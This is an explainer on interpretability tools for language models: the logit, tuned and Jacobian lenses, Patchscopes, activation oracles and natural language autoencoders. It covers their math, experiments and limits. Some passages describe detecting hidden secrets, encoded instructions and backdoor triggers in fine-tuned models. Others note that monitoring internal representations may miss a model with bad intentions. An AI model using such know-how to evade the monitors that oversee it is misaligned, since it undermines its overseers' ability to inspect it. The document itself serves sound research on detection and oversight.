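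The toy model shows how success at that task can cause the failure. The matrix that swaps coordinates is correct if the middle layer represents "Mars" with the coordinate that the final layer uses for "red". But the final outputs would be the same if the coordinates never changed and the later layers carried out a real reasoning step that turned "red" into "Mars" and "Mars" into "red". Training would therefore find the same matrix. In this second case, the logit lens's "red" is the correct reading of the middle layer, while the trained lens carries out the reasoning step itself and gives the result before the model has computed it.

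Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on directions that matter to the model. They searched for the direction whose removal most changed the lens's output, then the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they set the activation's component along it to its average value. They then removed the same directions from the model itself. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model, and they found no direction that strongly affected the lens but had little effect on the model.

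In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the part of an activation lying along the ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from another text. The resulting changes in the lens's output resembled those in the model's output, and the resemblance was closer than with the logit lens at every layer.

These are good tests of whether the lens depends on causally important information, but a lens that skips ahead to the final prediction could pass both. If the activation represents "Mars" and the lens translates it as "red", deleting the "Mars" direction will make "red" less likely in both the lens's output and the model's. The lens correctly predicts the effect of the deletion, even though "red" is the wrong description of what the middle layer represents.

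A lens that better predicts the model's final output is also not necessarily a better guide to where an intervention will work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both lenses to choose the layer at which adding a direction to the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, would most increase the probability of a chosen answer. The logit lens found the best or nearly the best layer for four of five families of tasks, and the tuned lens for only one. For analogies, the logit lens correctly chose layer 24, while the tuned lens chose layer 21, where the intervention had only 8% of the effect it had at layer 24. According to the paper, the logit lens did better because it measures exactly what this kind of intervention uses, so the comparison somewhat favours it.

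The tuned lens is more reliable for questions about the model's output. Belrose and colleagues measured how difficult a question is for Pythia 12B by using the lens to find the layer after which the top answer stops changing. It doesn't matter for this measure that the lens misses intermediate steps. On all eleven tasks, the top answer tended to settle at later layers for questions that the model had learned later in training. This correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on eight of the tasks.

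### What survives in the scores

A lens reading could also be poor because it discards information. The affine map loses none if A_ℓ is invertible, because one can then undo it. Most of the loss comes from looking at only a few tokens' scores.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much is left when only two tokens remain. They showed three models that accept images a scene of coloured blocks, and asked whether a particular object was present, to be answered in one word. For each answer they recorded the tuned lens's scores for "Yes" and "No" at every layer, which they call a trajectory. They then trained probes to recover facts about the scene from these scores, from the residual stream, and from the model's final scores. For Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the results with linear probes were:

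| Source of information | Target's colour | Target's size | Average error in number of background objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Trajectory of "Yes" and "No" | 62% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Final scores of the top two tokens | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| As many final scores as in the trajectory | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |

The lenses were trained only on text, yet the trajectory retains much of the information about the object being asked about and some about the background, which the questions never mention. When given the scores for every variant of "yes" and "no", such as "NO", the probe recovered the colour 84% of the time, almost as often as from the residual stream.

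But nobody could see the colour by looking at the trajectory, which shows only "Yes" and "No" becoming more or less likely. A probe had to learn from many labelled examples how colour affects those probabilities. The absence of a word such as "blue" from the grid is therefore poor evidence that the activation contains nothing about blue.

The last row of the table also suggests that the middle layers are not special in this respect. Compared with a probe given the trajectory, one given the same number of the model's final scores did better on colour, equally well on size and slightly worse on the background. Fedzechkina and colleagues also found that tuned-lens scores from a single middle layer were almost always worse for prediction than the final scores.

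Detecting unusual inputs also doesn't require the lens's words to be right. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions, some with an added instruction to print a wrong answer, and ran standard outlier detectors on the tuned lens's layer-by-layer predictions. On five of nine tasks, the detectors separated altered prompts from normal ones perfectly or almost perfectly. A simpler method, which measured how far a middle-layer activation lay from normal ones, did just as well on those five tasks without translating activations into words.

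## The Jacobian lens: reading a layer by its average effect on later words

The tuned lens can show "red" before the model has worked it out from "Mars", because its training rewards any map that reproduces the model's final prediction. In July 2026, a team at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which has no such training target, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens is based on measurements of how the model's later output changes when an activation changes slightly.

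### From a small change to a matrix

Take the activation h_ℓ,t at layer ℓ and position t, and add a tiny amount to one of its coordinates. The later layers pass the change on. The final-layer vector shifts a little at position t and, because attention carries information forward, at later positions t′ as well. Dividing each shift by the size of the original change gives one column of a table, and doing the same for every coordinate fills the table in. This is the Jacobian matrix:

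∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

It belongs to one prompt and one pair of positions. The lens uses its average over many prompts, over all positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. The J-lens has no constant term like the tuned lens's b_ℓ, so it can't fill the early layers with "the" and "of" in that way. But it is an approximation, because a Jacobian describes the effect of small changes and the lens multiplies it by the whole activation, as if the effect of a large change were the sum of the effects of many small ones.

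Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many passages to keep a representation's general tendency to make the model output a word, and to remove effects specific to one prompt. When a prompt asks for the colour of the fourth planet, strengthening "Mars" makes the model more likely to output "red", so a Jacobian from that prompt alone would partly translate "Mars" as "red". Across a thousand unrelated passages, hardly any of which ask for a planet's colour, the most consistent effect of strengthening "Mars" should be to make the model more likely to output "Mars".

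The lens includes effects on later positions because models often retrieve words before using them, like "basketball" at "Jordan" in the earlier example. This means the lens doesn't show when a word might come. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that the matrix has no position index, so "basketball" at the top of a readout could refer to the next token or to one fifty tokens later.

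### Computing the average

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, from text similar to what models train on. For each passage:

1. Run the model and store its activations at every layer.
2. Pick one coordinate of the final-layer vector and add up its values over all positions. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, then gives the sensitivity of this sum to every stored activation. Text never affects earlier positions, so the sum automatically counts only t′ ≥ t.
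3. Average the result over positions t. This gives one row of J_ℓ, for all layers at once.
4. Repeat for every other coordinate.

The last step is to average the matrices over the passages. Each passage requires one backward pass per coordinate, so the largest GPT-2 would need 1,600 per passage and 1.6 million in all, although many can run together. The results below show that far fewer passages are enough. *JLence*, a code repository that reimplements the method on a Mac, used a small amount of text and took about 90 seconds to compute the matrices for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 13 minutes for one with 7 billion. After that, each readout needs only one more matrix multiplication than the logit lens.

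For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens. Taking medians instead of means, or holding the attention patterns fixed, made little difference. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which looks for hidden triggers in fine-tuned models, sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, computes an average matrix for each, and combines the eight matrices with weights. This could help where contexts differ too much for a single average.

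### The toy model again

In the toy model from the logit lens section, h = (2, 1) and the later layers always swap the two coordinates. Adding 0.01 to the first coordinate of h therefore adds 0.01 to the second coordinate of the final vector and nothing to the first. The Jacobian is the same on every prompt:

J = [0 1; 1 0]

So J h = (1, 2), and the lens gives "Mars" 51%, as the tuned lens did. It would also give "Mars" if the coordinates kept their meaning and the swap were a reasoning step that the model carried out on every text, because averaging can't distinguish a change of coordinates from a step that never varies.

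But most reasoning steps depend on the prompt. Suppose the coordinates keep their meaning and the model swaps them in only one passage out of ten. Then

J = 0.9 · [1 0; 0 1] + 0.1 · [0 1; 1 0] = [0.9 0.1; 0.1 0.9]

and J h = (1.9, 1.1), which gives "red" 47% and "Mars" 21%. Even on a prompt where the swap is about to happen, the lens shows "red", which is what the middle layer represents.

A linear map fitted to predict the final layer can differ from the average Jacobian even when both are computed on the same passages. Suppose the "Mars" coordinate is always either 0 or 1, and a later layer adds 1 to "red" whenever "Mars" is above 0.5. Across many texts, "red" is higher by 1 when "Mars" is present, so a linear regression translates "Mars" into equal parts "Mars" and "red". But raising "Mars" from 1 to 1.01 doesn't change "red", so the Jacobian has a zero there and the lens shows only "Mars".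 Thresholds in real models are smoother, so the difference is one of degree. A regression also picks up words that often accompany "Mars" in text without being affected by it, whereas the Jacobian measures the effect of changing one activation while the rest of the passage stays the same.

If activations followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the threshold would not make the two methods differ, because the average derivative would equal a regression coefficient by Stein's lemma. Yan and colleagues have used this lemma to analyse the J-lens as an approximate least-squares fit. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) objects that activations in language models are far from Gaussian, since a few are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The objection seems right, and the on-or-off "Mars" coordinate shows how much the shape of the distribution can matter.

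### J-lens vectors, the J-space and the usable layers

The rows of the matrix W_U J_ℓ are the J-lens vectors, one for each vocabulary token. Apart from normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of its vector with the activation. In the last version of the toy model, the vector for "red" is (0.9, 0.1), and its inner product with the activation (2, 1) is 1.9. Researchers can also use the vectors to intervene on the model. In Claude, deleting or swapping them changed the output more than the same edits did with the other lenses' directions.

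There are many more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors overlap and one can write the same activation as a sum of them in countless ways. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a few are strongly active at a time, and used this to define the J-space: the set of all activations that are sums of at most k J-lens vectors with no negative amounts, where k is usually 25 or less. In three dimensions, k = 1 would give a bundle of rays from the origin, and k = 2 a set of flat wedges, each between two rays. (When Barez and colleagues use the name, they mean the range of layers where the lens works best, which is something else.)

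Gurnee and colleagues got the figure of 25 by rebuilding activations from J-lens vectors. They added one vector at a time until the next improved the match less than a vector from an equally large random set would. In the middle layers, the median number of vectors was about 25. Together these vectors accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random vectors did. Most of the variation therefore lies outside the J-space, and a list of top words leaves it out.

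In Sonnet 4.5, on a scale where the last layer is 100, the readouts make sense from about layer 38 to layer 92. Several statistics change at about the same places:

- The scores show no clear peaks in the first third of the model. After that, a few tokens begin to stand out.
- In the middle layers, the same word tends to stay at the top over neighbouring positions. Earlier and later, it changes from token to token.
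- Agreement with the model's next token is close to zero early on, rises slowly through the middle and jumps in the last few layers.

All of these statistics depend on the lens, so they can't show whether the early layers hold nothing that could be put into words or hold something the lens fails to read. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and offer one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. They fed the model blends of two country names. In early layers the activation moved gradually as the blend changed, but from about layer 38 it jumped to one country or the other. Something does change in the model at that depth, but this doesn't prove that the earlier layers hold nothing that could be put into words.

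### Recovering words that the model does not say

To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts that require Claude to pass through a known intermediate word, which appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets cover multi-hop facts, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typos. For each prompt, they chose one position and recorded the best rank each lens gave the word there at any layer.

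The score is the share of words recovered among the top k tokens, averaged over a range of k on a logarithmic scale. A lens that always ranks the word first scores 1. If k ran from 1 to 100, a word whose best rank was 10 would contribute about 0.5.

The J-lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop facts and associations, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. It favours the next token, which in those two sets is a full stop or a line break.

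On the Mars prompt, for example, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens shows only fragments at the depth where the J-lens shows "color". *J-Space* (2026) gives a similar example from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and has it as the top word from layer 22 to 24, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26.

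The benchmark counts hits but not false alarms. A list with "Mars" in third place scores the same whether the other words are planets or nonsense. Someone who already knows the answer also judges each lens at its best layer. The results are good evidence that the J-lens misses fewer intermediate words than the other lenses, but they don't show how often a striking word in a readout means nothing.

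The J-lens agrees least with the model's next token, and the tuned lens agrees most. Through most of the model, the J-lens has a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, since they didn't build the lens to anticipate the output. That is reasonable, but pure noise would also score badly on this measure, so the case for the lens has to rest on the recovery scores and the interventions.

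### How much comes from looking ahead

The J-lens beat both of the others with matrices averaged over as few as 10 passages, and more text improved it only modestly. It can therefore be fitted with much less computation than the standard 1,000 passages require.

The choice of positions may matter more. Gurnee and colleagues also fitted versions that count only the effect on an activation's own position, or only the effect on later ones, and they describe the results as fairly consistent. An outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the paper interprets the same comparison differently, saying that versions limited to a single position beat the logit lens only slightly and that counting future tokens explains most of the gain.

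If so, the benchmark is weaker evidence than it seems for the usual explanation of the lens, which is that it corrects for coordinates that drift between layers. Much of the advantage would come from including words that the model is holding for later. But the reviewer also cautions against discounting the drift explanation, because Gurnee and colleagues report that the own-position version also looked better than the logit lens in the middle layers. The benchmark could easily fail to show this, because it takes the best result from any layer, and an intermediate word may still be present in late layers where the logit lens works well.

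### Limits that the paper states

Like the logit lens, the J-lens is limited to single tokens, and it lists words without showing how they relate. Gurnee and colleagues propose a way to derive vectors for longer words and phrases, but expect that it can be improved.

They also report that some readouts make no sense even in the middle layers. These could be noise from the averaging, concepts that have no token of their own, or real content that people fail to recognise. The authors haven't measured how often this happens, so anyone who tries the lens on a new model won't know what error rate to expect.

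The researchers used statistics to locate the upper end of the usable band, but they have no principled test for where intermediate content stops and preparation of the next token begins. They worked mostly with large production models and don't know how the results carry over to small ones. They don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a model with bad intentions, because well-practised behaviour may bypass it.

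### Other models

The reviewer's group fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, using 25 passages of 128 tokens. They left out the first four tokens of each passage, where activations are abnormally large. Several of the paper's main experiments gave broadly similar results on Qwen, though the middle band looked more like two or three overlapping bands than one block. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and on ambiguous sentences the lens showed one that means "what does this mean".

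*JLence* tested four smaller models on a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Ranks here count from 0:

| Model | Rank of "Paris" with the J-lens | Logit lens gives noise until |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2–4 by layers 7–13 | about layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11–61 by layers 8–10 | about layer 22 |
| Gemma-2-2b | about 89 by layers 7–8 | about layer 18 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0 by layer 25 | layer 31 |

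The gap is large, but "Paris" is the final answer, and the tuned lens is misleading because it gives the final answer early. "France" is the better test. In the smallest model, it was the top token at layer 6, just before "Paris" rose, which fits a model that finds the country and then the city. In Gemma-2-9b, "France" was among the next few tokens below "Paris", which doesn't clearly show which came first.

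*JLence* also found that the J-lens can agree with the model's next token more often than the logit lens does. The logit lens did as well or better in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but at layer 19 of the 7B model, the J-lens's top token matched the model's in 11% of cases, compared with 3% for the logit lens. The low agreement in Claude is evidently not a fixed property of the method.

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) gave Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English, prompts that contain a falsehood, such as a question about the population of "London, capital of France". On 29 prompts where the model went along with the falsehood, they checked whether the true word reached the top ten in a band of later layers. It did so 25 times with a J-lens fitted on 100 passages and 21 times with the logit lens. All four disagreements favoured the J-lens,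 but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.125).

The gap also depends on the rank cutoff. In the four cases where the lenses disagreed, the true word ranked 8th or 9th with the J-lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens, so a cutoff of 25 would have given both lenses 25 out of 29. In the first third of the model, each lens found some words that the other missed (six against four), which looks more like noise than an advantage. When Davide and Collovà deleted the false word's direction, the model returned to the true word about equally often whichever lens they used to find that direction.

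Some of the results don't carry over to looped transformers, which pass the text through the same layers several times. In one experiment in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, concepts the model was supposed to represent internally scored no better on the lens than matched alternatives, and asking for them made no difference.

A poor result can also come from a mistake in the code, and such mistakes are hard to notice. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports four wrong attempts that all gave plausible numbers. Only a comparison with a published lens revealed the errors. It is easy, for example, to confuse the activation that enters a layer with the one that leaves it.

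### The failure on GPT-2

The clearest negative result comes from the beginner's GPT-2 experiment mentioned earlier on word frequency. On the smallest GPT-2, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. On the medium model, it did clearly worse at 22 of 23 layers. At the other layer the two did about equally well, with a median rank of 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens. The code passed two good checks. It reproduced the logit lens exactly when J was set to the identity, and its derivatives matched the measured effect of small changes to within about one part in a million. These checks cover the arithmetic, but not choices such as which positions to average over.

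The layer counts come from a test of how highly each lens ranks the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens also comes last on this kind of test in Claude, so its loss here is only weak evidence against Gurnee and colleagues. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and part of its success in the early layers comes from the constant β. The gap is still surprisingly large. In the early layers, the J-lens typically ranked the right token in the thousands, while the logit lens never did worse than 43rd.

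The second test, which is harder to dismiss, measured how well each lens predicts the tokens one to five places ahead from layer 9 of the small model. The J-lens's loss was higher by 8 to 9 natural-log units at every distance, which means that it typically gave the right token a probability thousands of times lower. It should have had an advantage here, at least beyond the next token, because it is defined by a layer's effect on present and later words. In the medium model the gap grew from 5.0 one place ahead to 7.3 five places ahead, though one would expect it to shrink for a lens that looks further forward.

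Gaps this large suggest that the readout is distorted, not just short of information about later words. Giving every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability produces a loss of 10.8 units. No lens is likely to predict a word several places ahead with a loss below about 3, so the J-lens on the small model probably did worse than a uniform guess, which would require it to put most of its probability on wrong words.

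Two further results support this. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each passage improved the J-lens's average rank in the early layers of the small model from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. The logit lens still did better at every layer, but much of the original gap evidently came from a few unusual positions. An engineer working with GPT-2 medium found that the strongest directions in J were amplified about ten times as much as the direct path through the residual stream, and that they favoured punctuation and grammar. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J improved next-token agreement at every layer. Some of that improvement is automatic, because adding enough of the identity turns any J-lens into the logit lens. But at layer 12 the mixture did slightly better than the logit lens (0.294 against 0.275) on a small sample.

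The standard recipe therefore seems to work badly on small GPT-2 models, and the logit lens is the better choice there. This doesn't undermine the recovery results in Claude, because the GPT-2 experiment didn't test for unspoken intermediate words, which models this small may rarely compute. But the future-token result counts against the general claim that J-lens vectors capture what a model is disposed to say later. Repeating that test on a model the size of Qwen 3.6 27B, excluding the unusual early positions, would show whether the problem is with GPT-2 or the lens.

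## Having a language model describe an activation in sentences

A sentence could show how words relate, whereas a lens only lists them. Several methods therefore give the activation to a verbaliser, a language model that describes it in prose. The verbaliser is usually a copy of the model under study (the target model), so it starts out with much the same internal coordinates. The methods differ mainly in how much further training the copy gets.

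### Patchscopes: moving an activation into another prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, used no training at all. They ran the target model on one prompt and saved an activation. Then they ran it on a second prompt that invites a description, put the saved activation in place of one of the model's own, and let the model continue writing. If the second prompt is "Tell me facts about X", the saved activation goes in at X. In general, the operation is

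h̄(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

where h(i, ℓ) is the activation at position i and layer ℓ of the first run, and h̄(i*, ℓ*) is the one it overwrites in the second. The user chooses the second prompt, the position and layer in it, and the map f, which often leaves the activation unchanged. The second run can also use a different model. The logit lens is a special case, in which the activation goes straight to the last layer.

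At the last token of "Alexander the Great", descriptions from successive layers went from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander the Great. This happened in early layers, where lenses mostly fail. Patchscopes can also estimate the next token, using a second prompt that repeats random words ("cat → cat; ..."). In four models, this did better than the logit lens and a trained affine map from layer 10 upwards. However, the map was fitted by squared error, so it is closer to the regression in *Jump to Conclusions* than to Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens.

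Only the activation carries over from the first prompt to the second run, but the model's own knowledge can also affect the answer. If the second prompt is "The capital of X is" and the activation stands for France, the later layers may retrieve "Paris". Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the model may work out the answer from the activation even if the activation doesn't already contain it.

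### Activation oracles: training a model to answer questions

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed LatentQA, the task of answering free-form questions about activations, and fine-tuned a verbaliser to do it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about a million examples of three kinds:

- *Questions about instructions.* The target model has a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about it from the activations. This is Pan and colleagues' original data.
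- *Yes-or-no questions* from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive.
- *Predicting nearby text.* The oracle receives between 1 and 20 neighbouring activations and has to produce up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. These examples need no labels and make up about 600,000 of the million.

A prompt to the oracle might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one question mark for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, its own activation h at each question mark becomes

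h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the activation from the target model. The formula scales v to the length of h before adding it. Pan and colleagues had replaced h outright, but in Karvonen and colleagues' training this made the activations grow far too large. One consequence of the rescaling is that the oracle receives only the direction of v. The toy activations (2, 1) and (4, 2) would look identical to it.

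The main tests use target models fine-tuned to hold a secret that never appears in the prompt. In a game called Taboo, the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. When the secret was an encoded instruction, the scores were 59% and 52% respectively. The oracles equalled or beat the best alternative of any kind on three of four tasks, although they were trained only on activations from the original models, before fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracles often guess wrongly, because their training doesn't teach them to express doubt.

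### Natural language autoencoders: rebuilding the activation from the text

Training an oracle requires known answers, which mostly come from the text around the activation. Nobody has a list of correct descriptions of activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid needing such a list by testing whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

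The verbaliser receives the activation in place of one token's embedding, inside a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model's layers up to the one being read. It takes in the passages, and an affine map turns its last activation into a guess at the original. Both models train to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

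where h is the activation (scaled to length one), z is the description and R is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that gave better reconstructions more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the result as the fraction of variance explained:

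FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation, so a reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Raising the score for Gemma-3-27B from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Reading activations also takes a lot of compute, at around 500 generated tokens each.

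The verbaliser produces nonsense without preparation, so training starts with written examples. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a piece of text and describes what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of it. The verbaliser then learns to produce these descriptions from activations. This step alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Opus never sees an activation, so its examples are guesses based on the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The style of the examples also persists through later training.

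In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and adjusted related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead.

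A second demonstration shows that the edit does more than promote the word it contains. The user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earn a reward, and Claude usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a direction that made odd answers more common and worked better than a random direction.

These edits show that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model. They are weaker evidence that the original description was right, because changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of unrelated text might produce a similar direction. Testing this would be a useful control.

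The verbalisers also work to some extent on kinds of input they weren't trained on. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a Taboo model and had an autoencoder describe the difference. The autoencoder recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

### What a good reconstruction guarantees

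A description with a high FVE contains enough information for this particular reconstructor to rebuild most of the activation, but it can still be false. If the verbaliser wrote "Peru" whenever the activation stood for Mars, and the reconstructor learned to turn "Peru" into the activation for Mars, the loss would be just as low. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a sentence can pick out the right activation while describing it wrongly.

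Earlier work by Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method, supports the same conclusion. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took this accuracy mainly as a sign that the round trip works, rather than that the descriptions are good.

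Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so little of the information depends on exact wording or order. But these tests wouldn't detect the Peru code, since a French translation would still name Peru.

Deleting individual claims is a better test. On average, reconstruction suffered more when the researchers deleted a true claim about the text than a false one. This suggests that the reconstructor relies more on true claims, but the difference is too noisy to check any single claim. Deleting a false but related claim also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentions a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which still identifies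 the topic. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests how much a reconstruction depends on a claim by reversing the claim and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. It notes that a reconstruction can rely on wording whose content is false.

Descriptions can also leave things out. Suppose 95% of the variation in a set of activations reflects the topic and 5% reflects whether the model represents the prompt as a test. A description of the topic alone could reach an FVE of 0.95, far above the scores achieved in practice. A description also doesn't need to mention something present in every activation, because the constant in the reconstructor's affine map can supply it.

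*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives evidence that descriptions can become less useful even as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tracked several kinds of information in the descriptions. The descriptions improved on all of them over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at showing which technique the model had used on a maths problem and which period a book came from. Repeating the input text would also give a good reconstruction, so further training may replace useful content with details of the text.

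### False details

Verbalisers also confabulate, meaning that their descriptions include specific details that are untrue. In the couplet example, the description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common and that their frequency stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby positions were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent confirmation.

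Bazzani and Mossing reduced the problem by adding a short final training phase in which another language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they applied these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

All of this concerns claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. A verbaliser is worth using for its claims about what the model represents but doesn't output, and nobody knows how often those are wrong. Penalising false statements about the text may or may not make those claims about the model more accurate.

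### Can the verbaliser answer without the activation?

A more serious problem than invented details is that a verbaliser, being a capable language model, can answer from its own knowledge. Given an activation from "The Colosseum is in the city of", it might answer "Rome" because the activation represents Rome, or because it recovers "Colosseum" from the activation and supplies "Rome" itself. The answer would be correct in both cases, but in the second it would reveal only what the input was, which the user already has.

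In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalisers reveal anything about Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B that can be learned from a model's internal states but not from its input and output. They first took six sets of factual questions from earlier work, such as which currency a country uses, and compared the verbalisers with the same language model given only the text. For Llama, the text-only model and a LatentQA verbaliser were both right 64% of the time on average, and Patchscopes was right 38% of the time. For Ministral, the text-only model scored 68%, LatentQA 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

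Next, they trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from layer-15 activations, then gave the imperfect reconstruction and the question to an ordinary Llama. The Llama did at least as well as the LatentQA verbaliser on four of the six sets. The verbaliser could therefore have been answering from recovered text, though this doesn't prove it.

The most informative test used people who don't exist. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target model on biographies of invented people, each with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, but not the verbaliser. In one version, the attributes fit the stereotypes that go with the names. In another, the researchers shuffled them among the people, and in a third, both the names and the attributes were made up. The table shows how often each method gave the right country, using Llama:

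| Biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled attributes | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The verbaliser's score falls far below 72% in the next row, where the facts were shuffled. The target model had learned the shuffled facts too, so a verbaliser that read them from the activations should have kept a good part of its score. It evidently inferred the country from the name instead. Even with activations from the shuffled version, it matched the original attributes better than the ones the target model had learned.

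Finally, Li and colleagues did the reverse, giving the made-up biographies to the verbaliser and not the target. A faithful verbaliser would have nothing to report here, but the LatentQA one gave answers that matched the biographies in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some of this could be luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but 45% is too high for random guessing among ten equally common values.

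These results show that the older tests can't establish privileged information, and that these verbalisers often substitute their own knowledge. It is less clear whether the missing facts could be read from the activations. In the extended version of the made-up biographies, with the verbaliser trained on the same material as the target, a linear probe reached only 18% to 38%.

### Evidence that oracles read more than the text

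Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their more broadly trained oracles. On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14%, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. Typically only three to five of the hundred people shared a given attribute value, so always naming the same value would be right about 3–5% of the time. The oracles therefore seem to get some information from the activations, though not much in the open models. Karvonen and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned models' own knowledge of the facts is fragile. The models answer over 80% of open questions correctly but do little better than chance when the same questions need a yes or no.

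The secret-word game gives clearer evidence. The prompt never contains the word, and without the activations the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 secret words, so its average accuracy could be at most 5%. Four oracles in the calibration study described below do better.

Oracles that can name a planted word may still fail to follow a model's reasoning. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the released Qwen3 oracles in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026). In their cleanest experiment, the target model worked on maths problems that either included all the necessary information or lacked some of it. The researchers picked 54 short phrases that occurred in both kinds of problem, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether information was missing. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same answer for both kinds of problem, and it never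 correctly reported missing information.

In another test, about half of the oracle's answers were too vague to check. On topics censored in China, such as Tiananmen Square, the oracle sometimes revealed more without any activations than with them. It is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it has the same knowledge, and the fine-tuning apparently weakened the censorship. The oracle also had some successes. When the researchers steered the target model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected this before any change was visible in the text.

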